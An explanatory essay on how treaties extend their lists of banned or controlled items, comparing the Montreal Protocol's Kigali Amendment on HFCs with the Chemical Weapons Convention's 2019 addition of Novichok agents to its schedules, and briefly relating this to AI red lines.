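# Adding new items to prohibitions already in force: HFCs, Novichok agents and AI red lines

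## What does it mean to add an item to a prohibition already in force?

Many international treaties set out a rule in the main text and list the items it applies to, such as chemicals, weapons or species, in an annex or schedule. Negotiators fill the list with the dangers they know about at the time. Later, chemists make new compounds, or manufacturers replace a banned substance with one that turns out to have problems of its own. The parties then have to decide whether and how to add the new item, often decades after the treaty entered into force (became binding on them).

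An international agreement on AI would face the same difficulty. An AI red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement or law would forbid outright, such as letting an AI system decide on its own to launch a nuclear weapon. AI systems gain new abilities within months, so a fixed list of red lines would soon leave out some of the worst dangers.

Two treaties have added important items under very different rules. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, signed on 16 September 1987 and in force since 1 January 1989, limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, many of them once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Its amendment procedure comes from a looser agreement on which it builds, the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* of 1985, in force since 22 September 1988. The parties govern the protocol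 at an annual meeting, with the UN Environment Programme as secretariat. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs, refrigerant gases that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, has 193 parties and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs it through a Conference where every party has a seat, a smaller Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. The convention's Annex on Chemicals contains three schedules of substances that states must declare and open to inspection. In 2019 the parties expanded those schedules to include Novichok agents, a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed.

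Both treaties rely on a standing assembly of their members. Without one, every new item would need a new round of diplomacy. Such assemblies are fairly recent. Fitzmaurice (2023) traces conferences of the parties to the environmental treaties that followed the 1972 Stockholm conference. The drafters of those treaties wanted agreements that states could manage more flexibly.

### Widening, tightening and reinterpretation

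Widening a treaty means bringing a new item under it, while tightening means setting a stricter limit on an item it already covers. The Montreal Protocol has a separate procedure for each. The original wording of UNEP's *Article 2* required parties to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Under paragraph 9, the parties can deepen or speed up such cuts by a decision called an adjustment. To add a substance to an annex, paragraph 10 requires them to use the Vienna Convention's procedure.

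At their November 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, the parties both tightened and widened the protocol. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records a set of adjustments, binding on all parties, that brought forward the end of CFCs, and a separate amendment that added new substances, including the pesticide methyl bromide. A government that took no further action after the meeting therefore had an earlier deadline for CFCs but no duty on methyl bromide.

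Reinterpretation applies the existing words to a new case without changing the list or the text. How far it can go depends on the words. The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of jurists, found that international courts tend to let the meaning of general terms evolve and to hold specific terms closer to their original meaning. It cites a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over tourist boats on the San Juan River, in which the International Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the meaning of the word "comercio" in an 1858 treaty could change over time. The name of a single chemical on a schedule has no such flexibility. If a new compound falls outside the listed names, the parties must either add it or rely on a broader clause elsewhere in the treaty.

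The OPCW's members used a broader clause in 2021. The convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, so police may use tear gas. Some governments worried that others would use this permission to develop aerosols of anaesthetics and sedatives, which act on the central nervous system and can kill when inhaled in uneven doses. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declared such aerosols inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. It did not add any chemicals to the schedules or change the convention's text. It had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021) and passed by 85 votes to 10, according to the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report*.

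States disagreed about whether this was still interpretation. In *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021), circulated before the vote, the Russian Federation argued that an "understanding" must follow from rules already in the treaty and must rest on consensus, and that the draft failed on both counts. In Russia's view, the draft would create new duties and so needed a formal amendment that each state could ratify. Russia also objected that the draft neither defined nor listed the chemicals concerned. Dando (2020) reproduces a statement from the supporters' side that the decision would impose no new obligations and require no change to the convention. After the vote, TASS reported the objection of Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, that about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, pharmaceuticals and other fields.

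Shulgin's number carries little weight, because the decision covers only one way of using these chemicals for one purpose and expressly leaves their other permitted uses alone. The point about consensus is harder to dismiss. The International Law Commission presumes that parties who agree on a reading mean to interpret their treaty, not amend it, which favours the sponsors. But it also defines an agreement on interpretation as a common understanding that the parties accept, and ten of them had just voted against this one. The convention empowers the Conference to decide questions that the Council brings to it, so the decision stands as an act of the organisation, but whether it settles the treaty's meaning for the states that voted no is open to argument. Reinterpretation is quick, but a dissenting state can still deny that anything has changed.

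### Four legal routes to a longer list

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (not the ozone treaty also known as the Vienna Convention), an amendment binds only the parties that agree to it, unless states have written a different rule into the treaty being amended. They often do this for annexes.

An amendment that requires ratification follows the general rule most closely. A conference adopts the text, and each government then seeks approval at home, in many countries from parliament. The amendment takes effect once enough states have ratified it, and normally binds only those that have.

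If a treaty lets parties opt out of annex changes, the conference adopts the addition and parties then have a set period to refuse it in writing. When that period ends, the addition binds every party that has not refused.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified change procedure gives parties a period to object but no way to opt out. Under *Article XV*, any party may propose a change to the Annex on Chemicals. The Director-General evaluates the proposal, and the Executive Council recommends for or against it. If the Council is in favour and no party objects within 90 days, the change counts as approved, and it binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them. If even one party objects, the full Conference decides, by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. A change approved this way also binds the parties that voted against it.

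Some treaties also let the conference make a binding decision directly, without waiting for objections. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments work this way. The parties must first try for consensus, which in diplomatic practice means that nobody present formally objects, and may vote only as a last resort.

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a treaty has 100 parties, and a newly discovered danger, Solvent Z, is proposed for its list. Eighty parties want to add it. Fifteen have no view and never reply to letters about it. Five manufacture the solvent and oppose adding it.

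| Route | What happens | Parties bound |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification | 80 vote in favour; 60 of them have ratified five years later | 60 |
| Annex change with opt-out | The 5 producers refuse in time | 95 |
| Annex change after an objection period | A producer objects; the conference then votes 80 to 5 | 100 |
| Direct decision by majority vote | The conference votes 80 to 5 | 100 |
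| Direct decision by consensus | A producer objects | 0 |

The fifteen states that never reply account for much of the difference. They aren't bound by a change that needs ratification, but they are bound under an opt-out or an objection period, because a government that wants to avoid the new duty then has to say so publicly by a deadline.

Real treaties mix these elements, and labels can mislead. An "amendment" to the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention is much harder to obtain than the one in the table. A majority of all parties must vote for it and none may vote against, so one solvent producer could block it. It takes effect only after every state that voted in favour has ratified it, and it then binds the abstainers too. De Guttry (1991), in *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, thought the draft rule made changing the text virtually impossible. The negotiators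 kept it anyway, but they also included a separate procedure for changing the schedules, under which no single state has a veto.

### Why states accept less control over an annex

The obvious reason to make a treaty easier to revise is speed. De Guttry expected chemical research to keep advancing and feared that gaps would open in the convention unless its technical parts could change too. *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer 2007) describes the same pressure on environmental treaties, drawing on the legal scholar Jutta Brunnée's 2002 article *COPing with Consent*. Governments may act too late if they wait for firm science before negotiating, but they may pick the wrong target if they negotiate early. A modest first treaty that is easy to revise reduces some of this difficulty, because states can join while the commitments are light and the evidence is thin, then add to the list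 as they learn more.

Helfer's other reason is free riding. Every country gains when the rest give up a harmful substance, and each saves money by being the last to do so. An amendment that binds only the countries that accept it leaves that incentive in place. In the invented case, the five producers would go on selling Solvent Z, perhaps to countries that had closed their own factories. A change that binds all parties removes the producers' legal freedom to do this.

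States give up the chance to examine each new duty before it applies to them. Ratification gives a parliament time to ask what the duty will cost, and a government that dislikes the answer can choose not to ratify. With a 90-day objection period, there may be no domestic debate, and a foreign ministry with few lawyers can miss the deadline.

Safeguards reduce the loss. Helfer finds that treaties that let a majority adopt a change usually require ratification afterwards, while treaties that treat silence as acceptance usually require consensus at the start. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are the best-known exception, since a vote can in principle bind a state that opposed it, but the majority must be broad. The 1987 text required two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances. The later rule replaced the consumption test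 with a requirement for majorities among both industrialised and developing countries.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state bound in this way has consented. Some say it has, because it joined a treaty that contained the procedure and must have expected its duties to grow. Scott's *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* argues along these lines that the new procedures in environmental treaties push at the limits of traditional law without departing significantly from the principle of consent. Helfer, by contrast, calls lawmaking nonconsensual whenever it binds a state that has not affirmatively accepted the particular obligation. He cites the German jurist Christian Tomuschat, who considers advance consent to whatever a majority may later adopt a legal fiction. De Guttry thought the right to withdraw from the Chemical Weapons Convention partly made up for the loss of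 consent, but Helfer replies that leaving a treaty is often very difficult in practice.

Helfer's better argument is more about compliance than doctrine. International law has no police force, and a state that never wanted a rule has less reason to obey it. Procedures that bind every state put more states under a duty but may lower the share that carry it out. He does not think this trade-off is inevitable, because in some cases every state does better by complying once the others do. Global pollution is a less favourable case, where he expects compliance to depend on outside pressure and incentives.

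How much consent is at stake also depends on what the list does. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion bans any toxic chemical made as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a schedule. Adding a chemical to a schedule mostly brings declarations, inspections and closer limits on production. The Montreal Protocol does not control unlisted substances, so listing one ends a lawful trade. This difference partly explains why parties to the Convention could accept additions without ratification, while parties to the Protocol kept ratification for new substances and gave it up only for stricter limits on those already listed.

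The procedures that bind everyone have seldom faced serious opposition. When Helfer wrote, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had adopted every adjustment by consensus, although they had the power to outvote a minority. He concluded that nobody yet knew whether such procedures would work among fundamentally divided states. The OPCW's 2021 vote involved that kind of division, but it concerned the interpretation of the text rather than an addition to a list. Two days later, Russia's envoy told reporters that the decision ran counter to the convention.

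## How did the Montreal Protocol come to cover HFCs?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol helped to create the HFC problem. They were phasing out CFCs and HCFCs because these gases destroy ozone, and chemical companies developed HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons) as replacements. HFCs do the same jobs in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and fire extinguishers without destroying ozone. For years, factories could comply with the treaty by switching from CFCs to HFCs.

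But HFCs trap heat. Scientists compare greenhouse gases by global warming potential, which is the warming that a tonne of a gas causes over 100 years relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), the treaty text published by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, lists a value of 1,430 for HFC-134a, a common refrigerant. CFC-12, the older gas that HFC-134a replaced in many refrigerators and cars, has a value of 10,900, so replacing a tonne of CFC-12 with a tonne of HFC-134a cut the warming effect by 87 per cent.

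HFCs were a concern because their use was growing quickly. By 2016 world consumption was rising by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a tenth-anniversary briefing by the treaty's UN staff. Companies were still replacing CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs, and people were buying more cooling appliances every year.

### Why HFCs needed an amendment

The parties had already added substances to the protocol three times. In London in 1990, they added ten more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016), a detailed record of the Kigali meeting. The Copenhagen amendment of 1992 added HCFCs, hydrobromofluorocarbons and methyl bromide, and the Beijing amendment of 1999 added bromochloromethane. A 1997 amendment introduced trade licences but no new substances.

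HCFCs are the nearest precedent for HFCs. Industry adopted them as a less damaging substitute for CFCs, and the parties then restricted them too. By 2016 every party had ratified all four amendments to the protocol, so campaigners had reason to hope that a fifth would also become universal in time. But HFCs, unlike every substance the protocol had controlled until then, do not deplete ozone.

The parties could not limit HFCs by adjustment because no annex listed those gases yet. They needed an amendment, which is slower. Under the protocol's original wording, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, an adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN circulates it. The parties can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, but it takes effect only after enough of them ratify it.

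Parties that have ratified the Kigali Amendment can now tighten their HFC limits, or correct a gas's global warming potential, by adjustment, which is quicker than another amendment. Adding an HFC that is not on the list would still require an amendment. One delegate told Earth Negotiations Bulletin that "all that matters is that we got started". The parties had repeatedly sped up earlier phase-outs, so supporters could accept modest first targets and expect to improve on them.

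### A climate gas in an ozone treaty

On the last morning in Kigali, Russia's delegate, speaking also for Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, said that HFCs do not damage the ozone layer and fall outside the Montreal Protocol's mandate. The objection had some merit, because governments already had a treaty for greenhouse gases, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and its 1997 Kyoto Protocol covered HFCs.

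The Ozone Secretariat answers that the Vienna Convention obliges its parties to protect people and the environment from adverse effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. This is a strained reading of the old text, since governments wanted to limit HFCs because they warm the planet, whatever that does to ozone. But the parties were amending the protocol rather than relying on the old text, and states are free to give their treaty a further purpose. A government that thought HFCs had no place in the protocol could refuse to ratify the amendment.

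The practical case for using the protocol was stronger. Climate agreements deal with emissions, and HFCs escape from millions of separate appliances. The Montreal Protocol limits how much of a chemical countries produce and consume, which officials can count at factories and borders before any gas leaks. It also had a fund, a compliance committee and almost thirty years of experience replacing refrigerants. The parties also bore some responsibility, because their earlier phase-outs had created much of the demand for HFCs.

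The parties did not settle the argument of principle. The United States proposed a line for the preamble about the climate effects of moving away from ozone-depleting substances, but withdrew it after questions. Saudi Arabia and India wanted the text to address the climate treaties, which led to Article III of the amendment. Under that article, HFCs remain subject to states' existing commitments under the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, so both the Montreal Protocol and the climate treaties apply to them.

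### The negotiations from 2009 to 2016

Micronesia and Mauritius made the first proposal to add HFCs in 2009, at the parties' annual meeting in Port Ghalib, Egypt. The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted a second in 2010. *Nearly 200 Countries Adopt Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol* (2016), by IGSD, a Washington advocacy group that works on fast-acting climate measures, shows that both proposals were resubmitted every year until 2016. It lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states as the main opponents.

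For several years the parties argued about whether to set up a contact group, the informal working group in which delegates begin to negotiate a text. They worked by consensus, so opponents could block the proposals by withholding agreement to discuss them. The meetings of 2012 and 2013 ended without a decision on HFCs. In 2014 the parties agreed to hold a workshop on managing HFCs, with attention to safety and to countries with very hot climates.

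The opposition weakened in 2015. The 54 countries of the African Group came out in favour of an amendment, and India, until then an opponent, submitted its own proposal. That November, in Dubai, the parties finally set up the contact group and adopted the Dubai pathway, a plan to negotiate an amendment during 2016. The group began with a list of challenges set out in the pathway. In April 2016 the delegates agreed in principle on an exemption for hot countries. They finished the list in Vienna in July and then took up the four competing proposals, from North America, the island states, India and the European Union.

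The protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing body of experts, compared what each proposal would require of developing countries.

| Proposal | Emissions avoided by 2050, in billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Cost to the protocol's fund, in billion US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 75.9 | 3.4–5.3 |
| Island states | 74.9 | 4.6–7.0 |
| European Union | 53.3 | 5.6–8.5 |
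| India | 26.1 | 9.3–14.2 |

India's proposal would have avoided about a third as much as North America's and cost about 2.7 times as much. The American delegation concluded that acting early was cheapest and most effective. A likely reason is that each year of delay in a growing market leaves more factories to convert. The panel admitted that HFC consumption was hard to forecast, and its figures left out costs such as project preparation. Saudi Arabia, supported by Argentina, Egypt and others, asked for an estimate of all conversion costs.

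### What moved the reluctant states

In July, developing countries had discussed splitting into six groups, but in Kigali they settled on two. Most of them, including China, the largest producer, agreed to freeze their HFC use in 2024. Ten others (Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) would freeze theirs in 2028. The protocol classes wealthy Gulf states as developing countries because its criteria include low use of ozone-depleting gases per person when a country joined. Canada complained during the week that it was hard to negotiate over two sets of dates without knowing which countries would choose which.

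Several governments compromised on these dates. African, island and some Latin American states had wanted an earlier start. Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia had wanted 2025, and Thailand's delegate doubted that his country's industry would be ready by 2024. All three accepted 2024 but had their preference recorded in the meeting report. Russia and its four allies obtained a separate timetable from the other developed countries, with a more generous baseline and smaller first cuts. The protocol had never divided its members into more than two groups.

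Hot countries also objected because some alternatives to HFCs work less well at high temperatures, and the Gulf relies on air conditioning. The parties agreed that a country could claim an exemption if, over ten consecutive years, it averaged at least two months a year with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C. The exemption lasts four years at first and can be extended. It initially covered three kinds of air conditioner for which suitable alternatives might not exist. A country that uses it gets no money from the protocol's fund for the exempted gases. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*, no country had made full use of the exemption by the end of that year. This is weak evidence that no country needs it, because the ten countries with the later timetable face no limits until 2028.

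Developing countries in general also cared about funding. Developed countries finance the Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in 1990 to pay the extra costs developing countries incur in meeting their obligations. In Kigali, developed countries promised sufficient additional funds for HFCs. The parties also agreed on a long list of costs the fund should cover, including patents and royalties, lost profits from closed factories and compensation for displaced workers.

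On the final morning, Russia tried to make contributions for HFCs voluntary. The EU's delegate replied that this would undermine a very important part of the agreement, because many countries had accepted an amendment only on condition that funding would be provided. Russia gave way in return for having its objections recorded. A group of developed countries had offered $27 million to help developing countries start early, and American philanthropies added $53 million that only countries with the 2024 freeze could use.

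Substitutes already existed for many, but not all, uses of HFCs. They included HFOs (hydrofluoroolefins), a newer family of refrigerants with a much smaller warming effect. Australia argued against listing HFOs because they were replacing the worst HFCs, and India wanted the text to make clear that HFOs would stay uncontrolled. China had HFC-161 removed from the list on the last morning because of its very low global warming potential. The four proposals had named 22 gases in total, and the final list has 18. The parties left HFOs off the list, which gave chemical companies a commercial reason to support the phase-down because they could expect a growing market for the replacements.

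Even with most of these pieces available, the talks nearly failed. When the contact group broke up on Thursday night, it had not discussed several critical issues, and many delegates lost hope. But more than 40 ministers were in Kigali, along with the American secretary of state, John Kerry, so negotiators could not stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. Private meetings on Friday morning and an informal group that evening produced the final package.

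The closing session began at 1 am. Delegates went through the full legal text for the first time and mostly held back their remaining objections. Switzerland and Norway had already put off a proposal to discourage HFCs that were not on the list. The parties adopted the amendment by consensus at 6:54 am on Saturday 15 October 2016.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin credits the ministers, the private meetings and the persistence of a few delegates, which probably explain why the agreement came that night. The concessions on dates, money and hot climates better explain why India and the Gulf states were ready to agree at all. None of the reluctant states had to accept that HFCs belonged in an ozone treaty, and Russia was still denying that they did about an hour before the end.

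### How the phase-down works

The amendment added a list of HFCs, Annex F, to the protocol and set limits on them in a new Article 2J. Group I of the annex contains 17 HFCs. Group II contains only HFC-23, which has a global warming potential of 14,800 and is mostly an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22.

The limits apply to a country's production and to its consumption, which the protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. Officials calculate each figure by multiplying the tonnage of each gas by its global warming potential and adding up the results. A tonne of HFC-125 (3,500) therefore counts about as much toward the limits as five tonnes of HFC-32 (675).

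Each country's limits are percentages of its own baseline:

Baseline = average yearly HFC level in the baseline years + a fixed share of the country's HCFC baseline

The baseline includes an HCFC component because many countries were still moving from HCFCs to HFCs. Without it, a country that had not yet switched would have had a very low baseline and little room to adopt HFCs.

| Countries | Baseline years | Share of HCFC baseline added | Limit, as a percentage of the baseline |
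|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | 90 from 2019; 60 from 2024; 30 from 2029; 20 from 2034; 15 from 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 25% | 95 from 2020; 65 from 2025; 30 from 2029; 20 from 2034; 15 from 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2020–2022 | 65% | 100 from 2024; 90 from 2029; 70 from 2035; 50 from 2040; 20 from 2045 |
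| The ten countries with the later freeze | 2024–2026 | 65% | 100 from 2028; 90 from 2032; 80 from 2037; 70 from 2042; 15 from 2047 |

Suppose a developed country averaged 100 units of HFCs a year from 2011 to 2013 and has an HCFC baseline of 40 units, all in carbon dioxide equivalent. Its HFC baseline is 100 plus 15 per cent of 40, or 106 units. From 2024 it may use 63.6 units, a cut of 40 per cent, and from 2036 it may use 15.9.

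A country in the main developing group with the same figures would have a baseline of 126 (100 plus 65% of 40). The 2024 freeze would allow it 26% more HFCs than it had been using, and its limit would not fall below 100 until 2035, when it would drop to 88.2. The country would use some of the extra allowance to replace its remaining HCFCs, but the first limits would still be easy to meet.

The limits phase HFCs down but do not ban them. Every country may keep using HFCs indefinitely at 15 or 20 per cent of its baseline, and the parties can also grant exemptions. Because the limits are based on warming effect rather than weight, a country can use a greater weight of HFCs than before if it switches to HFCs that cause less warming. For example, 100 tonnes of HFC-134a count as 143,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Fifteen per cent of that is 21,450, which is enough for 173 tonnes of HFC-152a, which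 has a global warming potential of 124.

From 2020, factories that produce HFC-23 as a by-product must also destroy it as far as practicable, using technology that the parties have approved.

The amendment also includes a trade ban, which addresses the free riding that Helfer worried about. From 1 January 2033, parties may not trade HFCs with any state that has not accepted the controls on them, even if that state belongs to the protocol. China and India wanted the ban to start five years after the controls reached developing countries, and 2033 is five years after the later freeze. Earth Negotiations Bulletin gave the date as 2029, but the treaty text has 2033. The ban also needed 70 ratifications, a number the parties passed long ago.

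### Ratification and compliance

The amendment needed ratification by only 20 parties, about a tenth of the total, to enter into force. It met that condition on 17 November 2017, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017), and took effect on the earliest possible date, 1 January 2019. A state must ratify the Beijing amendment of 1999 before or together with this one.

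The low threshold meant that the amendment took effect without most of the largest countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) shows that Russia joined in October 2020, China in June 2021, India in September 2021, and Brazil and the United States in October 2022. The United States had been proposing an HFC amendment since 2010, yet it ratified almost three years after Argentina, one of the early opponents. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan joined only in September and October 2025.

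By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Those that had not included Iran, Iraq and Qatar, which had been given the later timetable, and Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which had received the same concessions as Russia. Ukraine, Algeria, Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had not ratified either. Flexible terms helped produce a consensus in 2016 but did not guarantee that the states offered them would ratify within ten years. The trade ban may lead some of these states to ratify as 2033 approaches.

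Members have mostly complied so far. A July draft of the anniversary briefing, the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), reports that all but one of the developed countries met their first two targets. Almost all developing countries in the main group met the 2024 freeze, though a few had to correct their baseline data. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

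In developing countries the peak came in 2022, and the Ozone Secretariat treats the fall since then as a significant achievement, well ahead of any obligation. But some of the peak may reflect stockpiling. When the parties agreed on the baselines in 2016, the baseline years for developing countries were still to come, so a country that bought more HFCs in those years would get a higher limit. For most developing countries, the last of those years was 2022. The totals alone are not enough to determine how much of the peak was stockpiling.

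These figures also depend on what governments report. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed a persistent gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the larger amounts implied by atmospheric measurements. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share observational data voluntarily and asked the protocol's scientists for more analysis.

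At the same meeting, the parties had to act on the promise of sufficient money. They agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported during the talks. The agreed sum is 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate and must pay for phasing out HCFCs as well as reducing HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat nevertheless called the support adequate.

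### How much warming the amendment avoids

The usual estimate is that the amendment will prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, which is the top of the 0.3 to 0.5°C range cited by the IISD, the institute that publishes Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that it will prevent 0.1°C of warming by the middle of the century and avoid emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050.

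All these figures compare the agreed timetable with a world without the Kigali Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat expects that without the amendment, HFC emissions would almost triple, from 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The amendment's own effect is smaller if governments would have limited HFCs anyway under their own laws. The estimates also assume that countries carry out the whole timetable, most of which still lies ahead. Most developing countries do not have to make their first cut until 2029, and India and the Gulf states not until 2032.

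Some sources, such as the Ozone Secretariat's online overview *Kigali*, give a larger figure of about 1°C. It includes the benefit of cooling equipment that would use less electricity. The amendment does not require any country to improve energy efficiency, though the parties decided in 2016 to study it and the fund now pays for some improvements.

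## How did the Chemical Weapons Convention come to list Novichok agents?

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to list Novichok agents about thirteen months after the first formal proposal. The change bound all 193 parties without ratification, including Russia, which Britain had accused of using a Novichok agent in an English city. No party had used the convention's procedure for changing its list of chemicals before (OPCW, 2021). By comparison, the Kigali Amendment took seven years to negotiate, and some parties to the Montreal Protocol have still not accepted it.

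### What the schedules are for

The convention's general-purpose criterion already banned Novichok agents as weapons. The schedules exist so that compliance can be checked, and they determine many of the sites that OPCW inspectors visit. According to a US regulation of January 2021 (Justia, 2021), the aim is to provide transparency and to verify that neither public bodies nor private companies are doing what the convention forbids.

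The schedules group chemicals by how much peaceful use they have. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes Schedule 1 as a list of chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that could be used as weapons but also have peaceful uses in smaller quantities, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry uses on a large scale.

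Schedule 1 has the strictest rules. A state may run one small production facility, one facility for work on protection against chemical weapons, and others for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. The OPCW (2021) reported that 23 states had declared 27 such facilities by the end of 2020. Although the pandemic had stopped most travel, inspectors visited seven of them that year, about a quarter, compared with about one in a hundred of the Schedule 3 sites open to inspection.

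The Schedule 1 rules did not apply to Novichok agents before they were listed. A laboratory could make a small amount for permitted research without declaring it under those rules, and inspectors had no routine way to learn about the work.

### Why the negotiators left Novichok agents out

Soviet chemists developed Novichok agents from the 1970s in a secret programme called Foliant. Western governments knew about it by the 1990s, Costanzi and Koblentz write, but did not try to have the agents listed before the convention opened for signature in 1993. They were afraid of exposing their intelligence sources and methods. Because the convention's schedules are public, they also worried that listing a new class of nerve agent would help others to make it.

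Russia was the other government that could have spoken up, and it has always denied researching or producing the agents.

Costanzi and Koblentz cite no documents for the Western motives, but British diplomats were still voicing the second of these in 2019. In the *Statement by Nicola Stewart* (2019), Britain's deputy representative said her country had tried to keep other parties informed about the Salisbury investigation without telling non-state groups exactly what the poison was. She complained that papers from some countries, including Russia's proposal for the schedules, were spreading that knowledge.

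Novichok agents became less secret over time. In 2009 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme and then exposed it, published what he knew in a book. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011. But Kelle, who was a policy officer at the OPCW during the events of 2018 and 2019, writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that published accounts contradicted one another and no available evidence could confirm any of them. The governments with better information kept it secret, so the schedules did not change until someone used one of the agents.

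### The procedure step by step

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a time limit for most stages of a change to the schedules. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who passes it to the other parties and the Executive Council. Any party may add information. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General must evaluate its consequences for the convention. The Council must recommend adoption or rejection within 90 days of the same date, so it may have only a month to study the evaluation.

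States parties then have 90 days to object to the Council's recommendation, whether it is to adopt or reject the proposal. A single objection sends the proposal to the Conference, which decides it at its next session as a matter of substance, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. An approved change takes effect after 180 days unless the Council recommends a different period or the Conference sets one.

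An uncontested change therefore takes about a year. An objection delays the proposal until the next Conference, which normally meets once a year, but does not defeat it.

A single state has far more power over an ordinary amendment to the convention, because one negative vote can stop it. The parties hold that vote only if a third of them, now 65, ask for a special conference within 30 days of seeing the text. If the negotiators had applied the same rules to the schedules, Russia could have kept Novichok agents off them permanently.

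The parties made two proposals in 2018, and the OPCW handled them separately until the last day.

| Step | Time allowed | Joint proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director-General receives the proposal | – | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
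| Council's recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: motion to recommend adoption fails |
| Objection | 90 days from receipt of the recommendation | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Conference decision | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| Notification to the parties | No fixed limit | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
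| Entry into force | 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

### From Salisbury to two rival proposals

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, and his daughter Yulia. Nine days later Britain told the Executive Council that Russia had very probably either used the agent or lost control of it. Russia called the accusation unfounded. At the end of June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley came into contact with the same agent in a discarded perfume bottle, and Sturgess died. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers over the Salisbury attack.

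At Britain's request, an OPCW team collected its own samples after the Salisbury attack. Several laboratories analysed them independently and confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The OPCW's report called it only a toxic chemical. According to Kelle, the word "Novichok" does not appear in the schedules or in the OPCW's technical documents about them, and comes mostly from scientific publications and some governments' statements.

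Governments first suggested changing the list within weeks of the poisoning. On 4 April Guatemala asked the OPCW whether the incident might lead the parties to use Article XV. Two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General draft changes to the schedules. Neither request had legal effect, because the process begins only when a party submits a proposal. Kelle thinks the governments calling for a change did not fully appreciate this. In May the Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board for advice on new nerve agents, and in July the board recommended that the parties consider changing the schedules. The process began in October, more than seven months after the poisoning.

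The joint proposal of 16 October covered two families of Novichok agents, including the one that contained the Salisbury agent. Russia answered at the end of November with a proposal in five parts. The first two covered a small portion of the same two families, and the third added one more Novichok agent. The fourth covered a different class of nerve agent, unrelated to Salisbury, which the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth covered another group of chemicals that some publications had linked to the Novichok name.

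The Council took up the joint proposal on 14 January 2019 and finished in just over two and a half hours. It recommended by consensus that the proposal be adopted. Russia let the recommendation through but "disassociated itself" from it, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019).

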